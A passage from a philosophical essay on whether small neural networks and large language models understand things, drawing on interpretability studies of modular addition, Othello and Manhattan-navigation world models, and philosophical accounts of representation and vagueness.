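Zhong and colleagues found traces of this weakness. When they removed all but one circle from the supposed Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles left, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the supposed Clock network's was 100%. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the supposed Pizza network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Before these changes, both networks answered every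 sum correctly, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject this distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, sorted the hidden units by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group as a whole. If a network had already added the angles, these inputs would trace a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as expected from averaging, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. The researchers conclude that both networks use the same method and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally.

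If they are right, the second step of the worked sum describes what the network achieves but not how it does so. The circles, the frequencies and the comparison with each possible answer would all remain part of the explanation. So even for a single-layer network and a task that fits in a small table, researchers were still arguing about part of the network's method almost three years after the first detailed account.

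The difference between adding angles and averaging points matters little to the question about understanding, because both are ways of working out a sum, much like the different methods of Block's Martians. The other networks that Zhong and colleagues trained are more of a problem, because we know that they gave the right answers but not how. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

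### Whether the network uses what we find

Researchers usually search a network for patterns that match the target, such as a map of a city, by training a *probe*. This is a simple program that reads some fact off the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. If we add a third hidden unit to the XOR network that fires when $x$ is on, and connect it to nothing else, a probe can read $x$ off the hidden layer perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. A powerful probe can also mislead us by computing the answer itself. For example, a probe with its own hidden units could learn XOR from the raw inputs alone, and we might wrongly conclude that the inputs already contained the answer.

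Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the part of their trained network that turns numbers into vectors, but the later parts made significant use of only five. Someone who looked only at the first part would have counted one more frequency than the network significantly used.

The usual answer to the objection is an *intervention*. We change the internal value that is supposed to represent something and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if $h_2$ detects that both inputs are on, forcing it to stay off should make the XOR network output 1 when both inputs are 1. It does, since $1-0$ is above 0.5. Switching the spare unit on or off does not change the output.

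*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip each other's discs. Each move was written as one of 60 symbols, each standing for a square. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, and Othello has far too many possible games to memorize. The network still learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers used probes to read the position of the discs from its internal values, and when they changed those values to represent a different position, its predictions changed to match.

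*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found a simpler way to read the board from the network. The probes worked better when they were trained to detect "my disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white. This strengthens the case that the network represents the board, because a simple probe is less likely to be working out the board itself. But the network was trained on games whose moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so at best it understands which moves are legal, not which are good.

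### The map inside the taxi network

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes transformers trained to predict the next turn on a route through Manhattan from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The researchers generated the routes between real taxi pickup and dropoff points in three ways, including shortest paths and random walks. The best network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets and bore little resemblance to Manhattan, and the network did much worse when they forced it to take detours.

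Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the network trained on random walks, instead of inferring it from the network's behaviour, and found a highly accurate one. (The network has 48 layers, so it is small only in the sense that its task is simple.) For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's internal values when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. To test for streets, they put the representation of an intersection into the network, added a move, and checked which intersection became more active. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.

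They also tested whether the network uses the map. They changed the taxi's internal position to an intersection next to its destination, while the actual route stayed the same. In a sample of 200 cases, the network chose the move that led from the new position to the destination 93% of the time. Without the change it never chose that move, and with randomly chosen intersections it did so 8% of the time.

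This experiment shows why the objection about probes is serious. Trained probes identified the taxi's position correctly 98.1% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues tried to change the position using the patterns those probes had learned, they succeeded in at most 59% of cases. The patterns that worked came from a simpler method, which compares the network's average state at each intersection with its overall average. Beckmann and colleagues could also predict the latitude and longitude of intersections almost perfectly from the network's values, but they don't claim to have shown that the network uses these coordinates. The same readout also had some success on an untrained network of the same design.

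Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's turns onto nonexistent streets to it losing track of where it is, which can happen even if its map is good. Its representations of 4,516 intersections overlap in a fairly small space, and the signal for the current position weakens on long, unfamiliar rides. The representation of another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi actually is. This happens mainly in conditions unlike those in training. In the test that produced the strange map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, and 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the correct position signal, that share fell to 2.7%.

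*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test for a similar reason. It used start and destination pairs that didn't require longer planning than the training rides, so that a failure to plan wouldn't be mistaken for a faulty map.

On a model-based account, the impossible streets no longer count for much against the claim that this network understands the layout of Manhattan. The network is more like the woman whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it, except that the network applies its map correctly on most rides. But the result doesn't carry over to the networks trained on other kinds of routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections by the same standard in two networks trained on shortest paths, one of which had some random variation in its routes. Those two networks almost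 never completed a ride with forced detours.

A claim that a network understands something also has to specify what it understands. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate part of the network's representation that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. So knowing the streets can be separated from knowing which way to go, and a single navigation score doesn't distinguish between them.

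### Predicting orbits without gravity

The evidence so far suggests that a network trained on the orbits of planets did not learn the laws behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts the paths of planets very accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's laws, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they gave the trained network a small amount of new data and observed how it extrapolated. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a little information about forces should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. Instead, its predictions fitted a formula for gravity that makes no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that training a network the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data) didn't help.

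The taxi network is a reason for caution here, because the orbit study also infers what is inside a network from its behavior on an unfamiliar task, and a network might represent forces without using them for that task. But nobody has found such a representation in the orbit network, and it didn't need one to make its predictions. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by gravity. The network may have as good a claim as Kepler did to understand where a planet will be next, but its claim to understand why the planet moves that way is much weaker.

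## How much sophistication makes the question worth pursuing

Researchers tested whether the orbit network had learned Newton's laws. The answer was close to "no", but they still learned something worth knowing. So asking whether a system understands can be worth some effort even if it understands nothing.

### Two thresholds

The *threshold of understanding* is the level of sophistication at which a system starts to understand something, if there is such a level. The *threshold of inquiry* is the level at which it becomes worth finding out whether the system understands. A system that probably doesn't understand can still be worth investigating, just as doctors test for many diseases that most of their patients turn out not to have. People who compare a small network to a rock often confuse the two thresholds. They are fairly sure that the network doesn't understand, and conclude that nobody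 needs to check.

It is worth finding out whether S understands T if three conditions hold:

1. The answer isn't already plain.
2. Some evidence that people could get would change the answer.
3. Something depends on the answer.

A rock normally fails all three. Whether a network passes can depend on what we mean by understanding. Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience, so someone who thinks understanding requires it may find the question open and important but have no idea what to test.

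A decision may depend on whether a system understands. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. People could agree on every fact about its performance and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they disagree about what it understands. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a system's purpose affects which account of understanding is useful. Performance may be all that matters in a tool. People who study a chess program to learn its strategies will care about the model inside it, and people may care about the history and experience of a therapist or companion.

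A theory can also depend on the answer. Putnam's question about what a rock computes was worth pursuing, but people learned about definitions of computation from it and hardly anything about rocks.

Asking whether a system understands is most useful when the system performs well enough that it might understand, but not so well that it clearly does. The question can be unnecessary at high levels of ability as well as low ones. Nobody needs to investigate whether a working accountant understands 2 + 2, because the answer is plain.

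### A test with a price

All the figures in this example are invented. A bank is thinking of using a small network to add up its accounts. Here "understands addition" means only that the network has a general method and hasn't just memorized a lot of sums. If it has a general method, the bank gains £10,000 by using it. If it doesn't, the bank loses £50,000. Keeping the present system gains and loses nothing. The bank thinks it 80% likely that the network has a general method, so using it without a test has an expected value in pounds of

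$$0.8 \times 10{,}000 - 0.2 \times 50{,}000 = -2{,}000.$$

The bank would therefore keep its present system. Now suppose that a test passes 95% of networks that have a general method and 5% of those that don't. If the bank uses the network only when it passes, the expected value is

$$(0.8 \times 0.95) \times 10{,}000 - (0.2 \times 0.05) \times 50{,}000 = 7{,}100.$$

If the test costs £1,000, the bank comes out £6,100 ahead on average.

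Next, somebody offers the bank a rock on the same terms. The bank puts the chance that the rock has a general method for adding at one in a trillion. Even if the test were just as reliable for rocks, a pass would raise that chance only to about 19 in a trillion, far below the 83% the bank needs before it should use anything. Since no result would change the bank's decision, the test is worth nothing to it.

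A test of the network can be worthless for the same reason. If the bank had been 99% sure of the network at the start, it would still be about 84% sure after a failed test, and would use it anyway. And if nobody plans to use the network, there is no gain or loss for the test to affect. (The example puts no price on curiosity. A researcher who wants to know how networks learn may have a good reason to test one that no bank will ever use.)

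### Six proposed conditions

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that a system might have to meet to count as understanding. Some are for understanding itself, and others are for having thoughts or representations at all, which understanding presumably requires.

Fred Dretske holds that a system that represents something must be able to get it wrong. Smoke doesn't misrepresent anything when there is no fire, because the mistake is made by the person who sees the smoke. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), he discusses sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into that water, where they die. We could say that such a bacterium is wrong about where the safe water is, or that it is right about the magnetic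 field, which is all it detected.

We can call a thermostat beside a candle wrong about the room or right about its own metal strip. Dretske thought that a system escapes this ambiguity if it can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ways to do so. Even if he is right that such a system can misrepresent things, misrepresenting seems to require much less than understanding. A toad that snaps at a pellet has presumably mistaken it for an insect, but few people would say that toads understand insects.

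Gareth Evans sets a stricter condition in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad can also think that John is sad. He argues that having a thought involves separate abilities, such as the ability to think about John, which the thinker can use in other thoughts. If a system responds to "John is happy" as a single block and can do nothing else with John, we have no reason to think it has an idea of him. A lookup table handles sums in this way. If all its other entries containing a 7 were deleted, it would still return the right answer for 7 + 5.

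The trouble is that a few lines of code can recombine words, joining every name on one list to every adjective on another. An animal that can remember where it hid its own food but can't think about where its neighbour hid some would fail the constraint, although it seems much closer to understanding something than the code does.

Woodward's condition, being able to say what would happen if things were different, separates noticing a pattern from knowing what depends on what. Someone who has only noticed that storms follow a falling barometer might try to prevent a storm by holding the needle up. A little understanding of the weather is enough to know that this won't work. But a lookup table could meet the condition by listing how far objects would fall on the Moon as well as on Earth, so it needs a limit on how the system finds its answers. The condition is also hard to apply to mathematics.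 The sum of 7 and 5 couldn't have been 13, so we can only ask what would happen if the inputs changed, and answering that is just doing another sum.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) compares degrees of understanding but sets no minimum. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. A formula for falling objects is therefore better than a long list of measurements. The modular-addition network is hard to judge by this standard because its weights take up far more space than a table of the same sums. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cites evidence that a network's complexity, estimated by how short a description of it could be, typically falls when the network starts to generalize. So the network may have compressed the sums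 even though it has as many weights as before.

A program that zips files can compress a table of sums and restore it perfectly, but it hasn't learned any arithmetic. Wilkenfeld can answer that the information has to be useful, and that nobody can get a sum out of a zipped file without unpacking the whole table. That helps, but the account then relies on usefulness to explain much of what shortness was supposed to explain.

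In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan explains representation through history, much as one might explain what a heart is for. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed at it. Similarly, the bacterium's magnets exist because they led earlier bacteria to safe water, so on her account a bacterium that follows a bar magnet to the surface has made a mistake about the water.

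Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". Under a history requirement, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures for that class showed strawberries. *Mechanistic Indicators* reports Mollo and Millière's (2025) argument that training is a kind of selection and can give a network's internal states functions of their own.

The best-known difficulty for accounts like Millikan's comes from a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of Davidson, which walks home and starts work on his papers. The copy has no history of selection or learning, so on Millikan's account its states represent nothing and it understands nothing, however well it talks. Millikan accepts this result, but many people see it as a reason to reject the account.

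Finally, some philosophers require conscious experience. Searle requires causal powers like a brain's, and in later work he ties meaning to consciousness. Bourget argues more directly that grasping a fact is a matter of experience. An example from Chen and colleagues makes this view appealing. You may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but feel that you understand it properly only when you see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

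However, people often feel that they understand something when they don't. And a mathematician in dreamless sleep still seems to understand calculus. Bourget's defenders can say that she would have the right experience if someone woke her and asked, but that makes her understanding while asleep an ability rather than an experience. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker role for experience. People may need to have felt love to build an adequate model of it, but their understanding may then consist in the model itself.

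### Three tiers for networks

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and tie them to things researchers have found inside networks.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responds more strongly to it than to other bridges. When they set this activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge.

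*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, for example that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may track facts as they change. Beckmann and Queloz place the Othello network here because it updates its record of the board with each move. They add that the network seems to rely less on that record near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb are good enough.

*Principled understanding* replaces a store of separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them. The one-layer network for modular addition belongs to this top tier. The *induction head*, another small mechanism, first found in a two-layer network, falls just short of this tier. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and "Michael" comes up again, the induction head finds what followed "Michael" last time and copies it. The procedure is general, since it works equally well on random symbols, but Beckmann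 and Queloz don't think it captures a principle that connects any facts.

Beckmann and Queloz don't treat a network's small size as a reason to deny it understanding. A one-layer network that does modular addition can reach their top tier of understanding on that one task, while a huge model that outputs a memorized answer reaches no tier at all. This seems right, but "tiers" is a slightly misleading word, because the modular-addition network reaches the top one with very little of what the lower ones describe. It has no changing situation to track, and its numbers are bare symbols. Beckmann and Queloz say its mechanism "functionally satisfies" the main conditions for explanatory understanding, which is generous, since the network can't be asked why a sum comes out as it does.

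They limit the claim by calling the network's understanding *crystallized*, because training fixed its method permanently. The adder has no *fluid* understanding, which would let it find a new principle when given a new kind of problem.

### The conditions and the four objects

| Condition | Rock | Lookup table (addition) | Thermostat (room temperature) | Small network (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
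| Can misrepresent | Has nothing to get wrong | A misprint is its maker's mistake | Wrong about the room or right about its strip | A wrong sum is its own mistake if training gave it the function of adding |
| Recombines concepts | No concepts | Each sum is one block | One response per state | Any digit in any place, but it can only add them |
| Answers "what if" | No | Only for listed sums | Responds to other temperatures but takes no questions | Handles changed digits but not other ways of counting |
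| Compresses the target | Nothing to compress | No, one entry per sum | Too few cases to shorten | Yes, very clearly with 57 parameters |
| Right history | None | Depends on who filled it in | Engineers chose its function | Yes, if training is selection |
| Conscious experience | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it, and no accepted test |
| Three tiers | None | None | Probably none | Top tier for modular addition |

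Several of these entries are guesses about how a philosopher would apply a condition, since most of the philosophers weren't writing about adding machines. Only the row on experience gives no reason to treat the network differently from the rock. Anyone who dismisses the network by comparing it to a rock is probably relying on the experience condition, and would do better to say so and defend it.

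### Only degrees

There may be no threshold for understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a misconception that a system either has a cognitive capacity at a human level or lacks it completely, and notes that these capacities vary considerably among people. Every account of understanding that Chen and colleagues describe also allows for degrees. For example, a model that includes Newton's laws is deeper than one that includes only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

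Understanding can come in degrees without everything having some. Wealth comes in degrees, but someone who owns nothing isn't a little bit rich. A rock can likewise have no understanding, so someone who holds this view can agree with Searle that his car understands nothing.

We can't always say which of two systems understands more. The table of falling distances scored higher than the formula on one test, but the formula captured how distance depends on time. If performance and structure both count, we have to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other, and we can't work that out from the facts about falling objects. Ranking every system from rock to physicist on a single scale is therefore probably as unrealistic as drawing a single line between those that understand and those that don't.

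### From a postcard to a pupil

The simplest example is a card that says "1 + 1 = 2". A postcard can list the 100 single-digit sums, and a table can list all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. None of these calculates anything. A program that stores only the 100 single-digit sums but has a rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. A larger program can also find the mistake in somebody else's sum. The largest can do all this and show what a sum would look like if people counted in eights.

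The step from the table to the first program looks like a clean break, but we can fill it in. Take the table of 10,000 sums and replace one entry with an instruction to work out that sum from the single digits. Then replace another. After 9,900 replacements, only the 100 single-digit sums remain. This suggests an argument:

1. The complete table doesn't understand how to add two-digit numbers.
2. Replacing one stored sum with a calculation never turns a system that doesn't understand into one that does.
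3. So the program at the end doesn't understand either.

This reasoning is mistaken, because it would also show that no child ever learns to add. A child also learns by small steps, and no single sum takes the child from being unable to add to being able to. The mistake must be in the second premise, but it is hard to say which replacement makes it false.

Philosophers have met this problem with words like "bald" and "heap". Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that there is a sharp line and that we can't know where it is. Kit Fine developed a different answer in 1975. On his view, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose that "understands addition" has three reasonable precise meanings:

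- **A:** the system works out sums that it hasn't stored
- **B:** it also finds mistakes in other people's sums
- **C:** it also shows how a sum would look if people counted in eights

| System | A | B | C | "It understands addition" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card with one sum | No | No | No | False |
| Postcard with 100 sums | No | No | No | False |
| Table with 10,000 sums | No | No | No | False |
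| Program that carries | Yes | No | No | Indeterminate |
| Program that also finds mistakes | Yes | Yes | No | Indeterminate |
| Program that also counts in eights | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |

So a blurred boundary can leave some answers indeterminate without making the question meaningless. We couldn't have filled in the first and last rows if "understands addition" had no meaning, and we need to know roughly what it means even to recognise the middle rows as borderline. (Williamson's argument against sentences that are neither true nor false is a problem for Fine's view too, so his followers have to give up one of the principles behind it.)

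More testing won't settle the vague question for the borderline programs. Anyone with a use for such a program should ask one of the precise questions instead. For example, a bank that wants to check its clerks' work needs B and has no use for C.

Some disagreements about this series go beyond borderline cases. Searle would answer no in every row, because he thinks A, B and C all leave out what matters. By contrast, Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* argues that the wiring between a brain's inputs and outputs makes no difference to whether it thinks. Pelczar describes a computer that replaces your brain, exchanging radio signals with your body and looking up each response in a gigantic set of spreadsheets. If the spreadsheets gave the same outputs as your brain for the same inputs, then on a view like Pelczar's the computer would have your beliefs. Making a table larger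 could then eventually produce a thinker, but the table would have to cover everything a brain responds to, and a table of sums falls far short of that.

### Language models

The question is more clearly worth pursuing for large language models than for any of the four objects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided over whether these models understand what they read and write, so the answer isn't obvious to the people who study it. New evidence keeps arriving, and people already rely on the models.

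Not everyone thinks this is the right question. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats it as secondary to the question of where meaning arises when a person and a model exchange words. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) considers it irrelevant whether a model has human-like understanding, because to use "justice" correctly, the model only has to master how the word relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of others. But on an ability-based account, mastering those relations is already a good part of understanding the word, so the paper seems to avoid the term "understanding" more than the question.

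People who deny that language models understand often point to how the models learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* recalls Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He argued that symbols must at some point connect with something outside language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar view from Goddu and colleagues, that current models produce language without a grounded grasp of meaning or truth. It also cites Yildirim and Paul, who grant the models *instrumental knowledge*, meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not the kind of conceptual understanding that people have.

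A second reason to deny that the models understand concerns how we test them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the error with a few questions.

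They make this exact as follows. An *interpretation* $f$ of a concept sorts possible uses into valid and invalid ones, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set $S$ of questions such that any human interpretation that matches $f^*$ on all of $S$ matches it everywhere. A language model has *potemkin understanding* if

$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x \in S,\qquad \text{but}\qquad f \neq f^*.$$

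It passes a test that only a person who understood could pass, and yet it misunderstands. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were all façade.)

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, the reported failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is what random guessing would score, so the models got a little over a quarter of these questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

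These failures are surprising, but they don't quite establish the contrast with people. Students often recite definitions they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone for humans either. Mancoridis and colleagues partly checked this by also requiring some correct uses of the concept, but this improved later performance only modestly. They rely on examples, not a comparison group, to support the claim that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Their definition of understanding is also very strict, because a single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$. Anyone who thinks understanding comes in degrees will want to know how often and how badly a model goes wrong.

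The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't infer much from their failure rates about the best systems of late 2026. The point about exams depends less on the models' age. Until someone shows that a new model's mistakes follow human patterns, its high score on a test designed for people is weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a person.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with OpenAI's o3 at persuasion. People did significantly better when success required them to plan around someone's mental states, which takes *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The model did better in two further experiments that relaxed this requirement, perhaps because it could link behaviour to strategies without representing the mental states behind that behaviour. Its success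 in those experiments may therefore not show that it understood the people it was persuading.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave altered versions of standard tests to models that reason step by step before answering. The models failed completely on only two of the variations. The scoring was somewhat lenient, since a model could still earn a point by correcting itself when asked for its reasons. But a system that had only memorized the standard tests should have failed far more often.

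Those who grant models some understanding also rely on what researchers have found inside them. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next word doesn't tell us how it does so. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that it is premature to dismiss the possibility of understanding. Pelczar notes that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go further and argue that existing models are cognitive agents like us. Pelczar doesn't think we can judge that yet, but takes the possibility seriously.

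Beckmann and Queloz give a more qualified yes. They think that language models contain mechanisms from every tier, along with a lot of memorization, and that these often contribute to the same answer at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last digit and the last two digits, and got 95. It calculated the sum instead of retrieving a stored one, though it didn't use the method taught in schools.

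The mixture also explains some failures. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows an argument's form, but mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated the mixture more directly by removing the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

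Nobody can answer "Do language models understand?" without a narrower S and T. A model may work out one answer and recite the next, and a right answer doesn't show which it did. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think a model can have real understanding and still not deserve the trust we would give a person who had it. They also granted that models at the time usually had more difficulty than people with the ARC puzzles, which require finding a new rule on the spot. Newer models may do better.

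Higher scores won't persuade everyone who denies that a model understands, and on some accounts they shouldn't. In reply to Harnad's argument, some philosophers say that a model is connected to strawberries through the people who wrote about them, and who had seen and eaten some. But developers now also train models on text that other models wrote. Chen and colleagues point out that this can improve a system's performance while weakening its link to the world. If understanding requires that link, a model could get better at answering questions about strawberries while understanding them less.
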